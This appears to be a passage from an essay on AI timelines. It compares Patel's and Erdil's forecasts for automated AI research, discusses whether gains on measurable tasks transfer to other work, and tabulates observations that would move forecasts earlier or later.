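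The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI research needs these abilities less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, but an AI company is mostly satisfied if a new method makes its models better. Many possible improvements are also easy to test, for example by checking how well a model predicts text it hasn't encountered.

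Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a median date of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives a 10% to 20% chance that AI research will speed itself up enormously within three years. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AI Futures Project publishes AI forecasts, puts the chance above 50%. The 2030 and 2040 dates are for slightly different events, since an AI could match every expert some time before it automated all work.

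Erdil traces the disagreement to a feedback loop in which better AI makes further progress without more chips or outside data. That loop leads to AI that can do everything only if improvements found on easily measured tasks carry over to other tasks. Patel assumes they do. Erdil's doubts about progress with fixed data give a reason to question that assumption, although Erdil doesn't describe the dispute as one about transfer.

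Patel defends the assumption in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Patel accepts that GPT-6 is still narrow, because it can solve famous mathematical problems but can't replace a video editor. Patel argues, however, that it does almost everything better than GPT-3 did, and that automated research could produce a similar advance in one year. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, and it went on to work for text and images generally. Patel also cites a study with Jerry Han in which better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better architectures did. The data improved mainly because AI researchers filtered it and added artificial examples, which they could do without expertise in other fields.

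This is good evidence that methods transfer, but weaker evidence that skills do. The same kinds of network are useful in many fields, but the models that predicted insurance denials well had first trained on records of past denials. A method that AI discovers in a laboratory may still need fresh data or a new environment before it works for a particular job.

Suppose AI needs another ten years of progress at the present rate, and automated research can make progress ten times as fast. If all of the work speeds up, the wait is one year. If a fifth of it depends on slow feedback from the outside world, the wait is 2.8 years, and if half does, it is 5.5 years. A small disagreement about transfer can therefore matter more than a large one about the speed of automated research.

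Recent evidence supports part of the feedback loop. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI's help with research. Davidson (*Updates from METR report*, 2026) takes this as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research soon, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A shortage of computing power for experiments hasn't prevented progress from doubling in speed, but it could still prevent a tenfold speedup. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 (*Research acceleration*, September instalment, 2026), so the next two years should test much of this.

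### What would shift a forecast

| Observation | Direction | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Training on checkable problems also improves judgement, such as designing useful evaluations | Earlier | Existing environments cover more work than expected |
| Developers keep needing a new environment for each occupation | Later | The number of environments limits progress |
| Experts find AI-built environments as useful as human-built ones | Earlier | Faster production can make up for weak transfer |
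| The 80% horizon on real tasks starts doubling as fast as benchmark horizons | Earlier | Agents need less supervision |
| Benchmark horizons grow more slowly as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of computation | Later | Recent growth came partly from a one-time increase in spending |
| Research keeps accelerating at a company with a fixed supply of chips | Earlier | The feedback loop doesn't depend on more hardware |
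| Models of the same age and cost still have strongly correlated scores | Slightly earlier | A shared ability becomes a likelier explanation than shared spending |
| New methods raise scores in mathematics and code but not in other work | Later | Patel's assumption about transfer fails |

Some impressive achievements would barely help decide between Patel's and Erdil's forecasts, because both allow for them. Erdil, for example, expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. More famous proofs by AI would also be weak evidence of transfer, since mathematics is already the field where training on tasks with checkable answers has worked best. An agent that did a video editor's job well without special training in editing would be much stronger evidence that agentic AI will arrive early.
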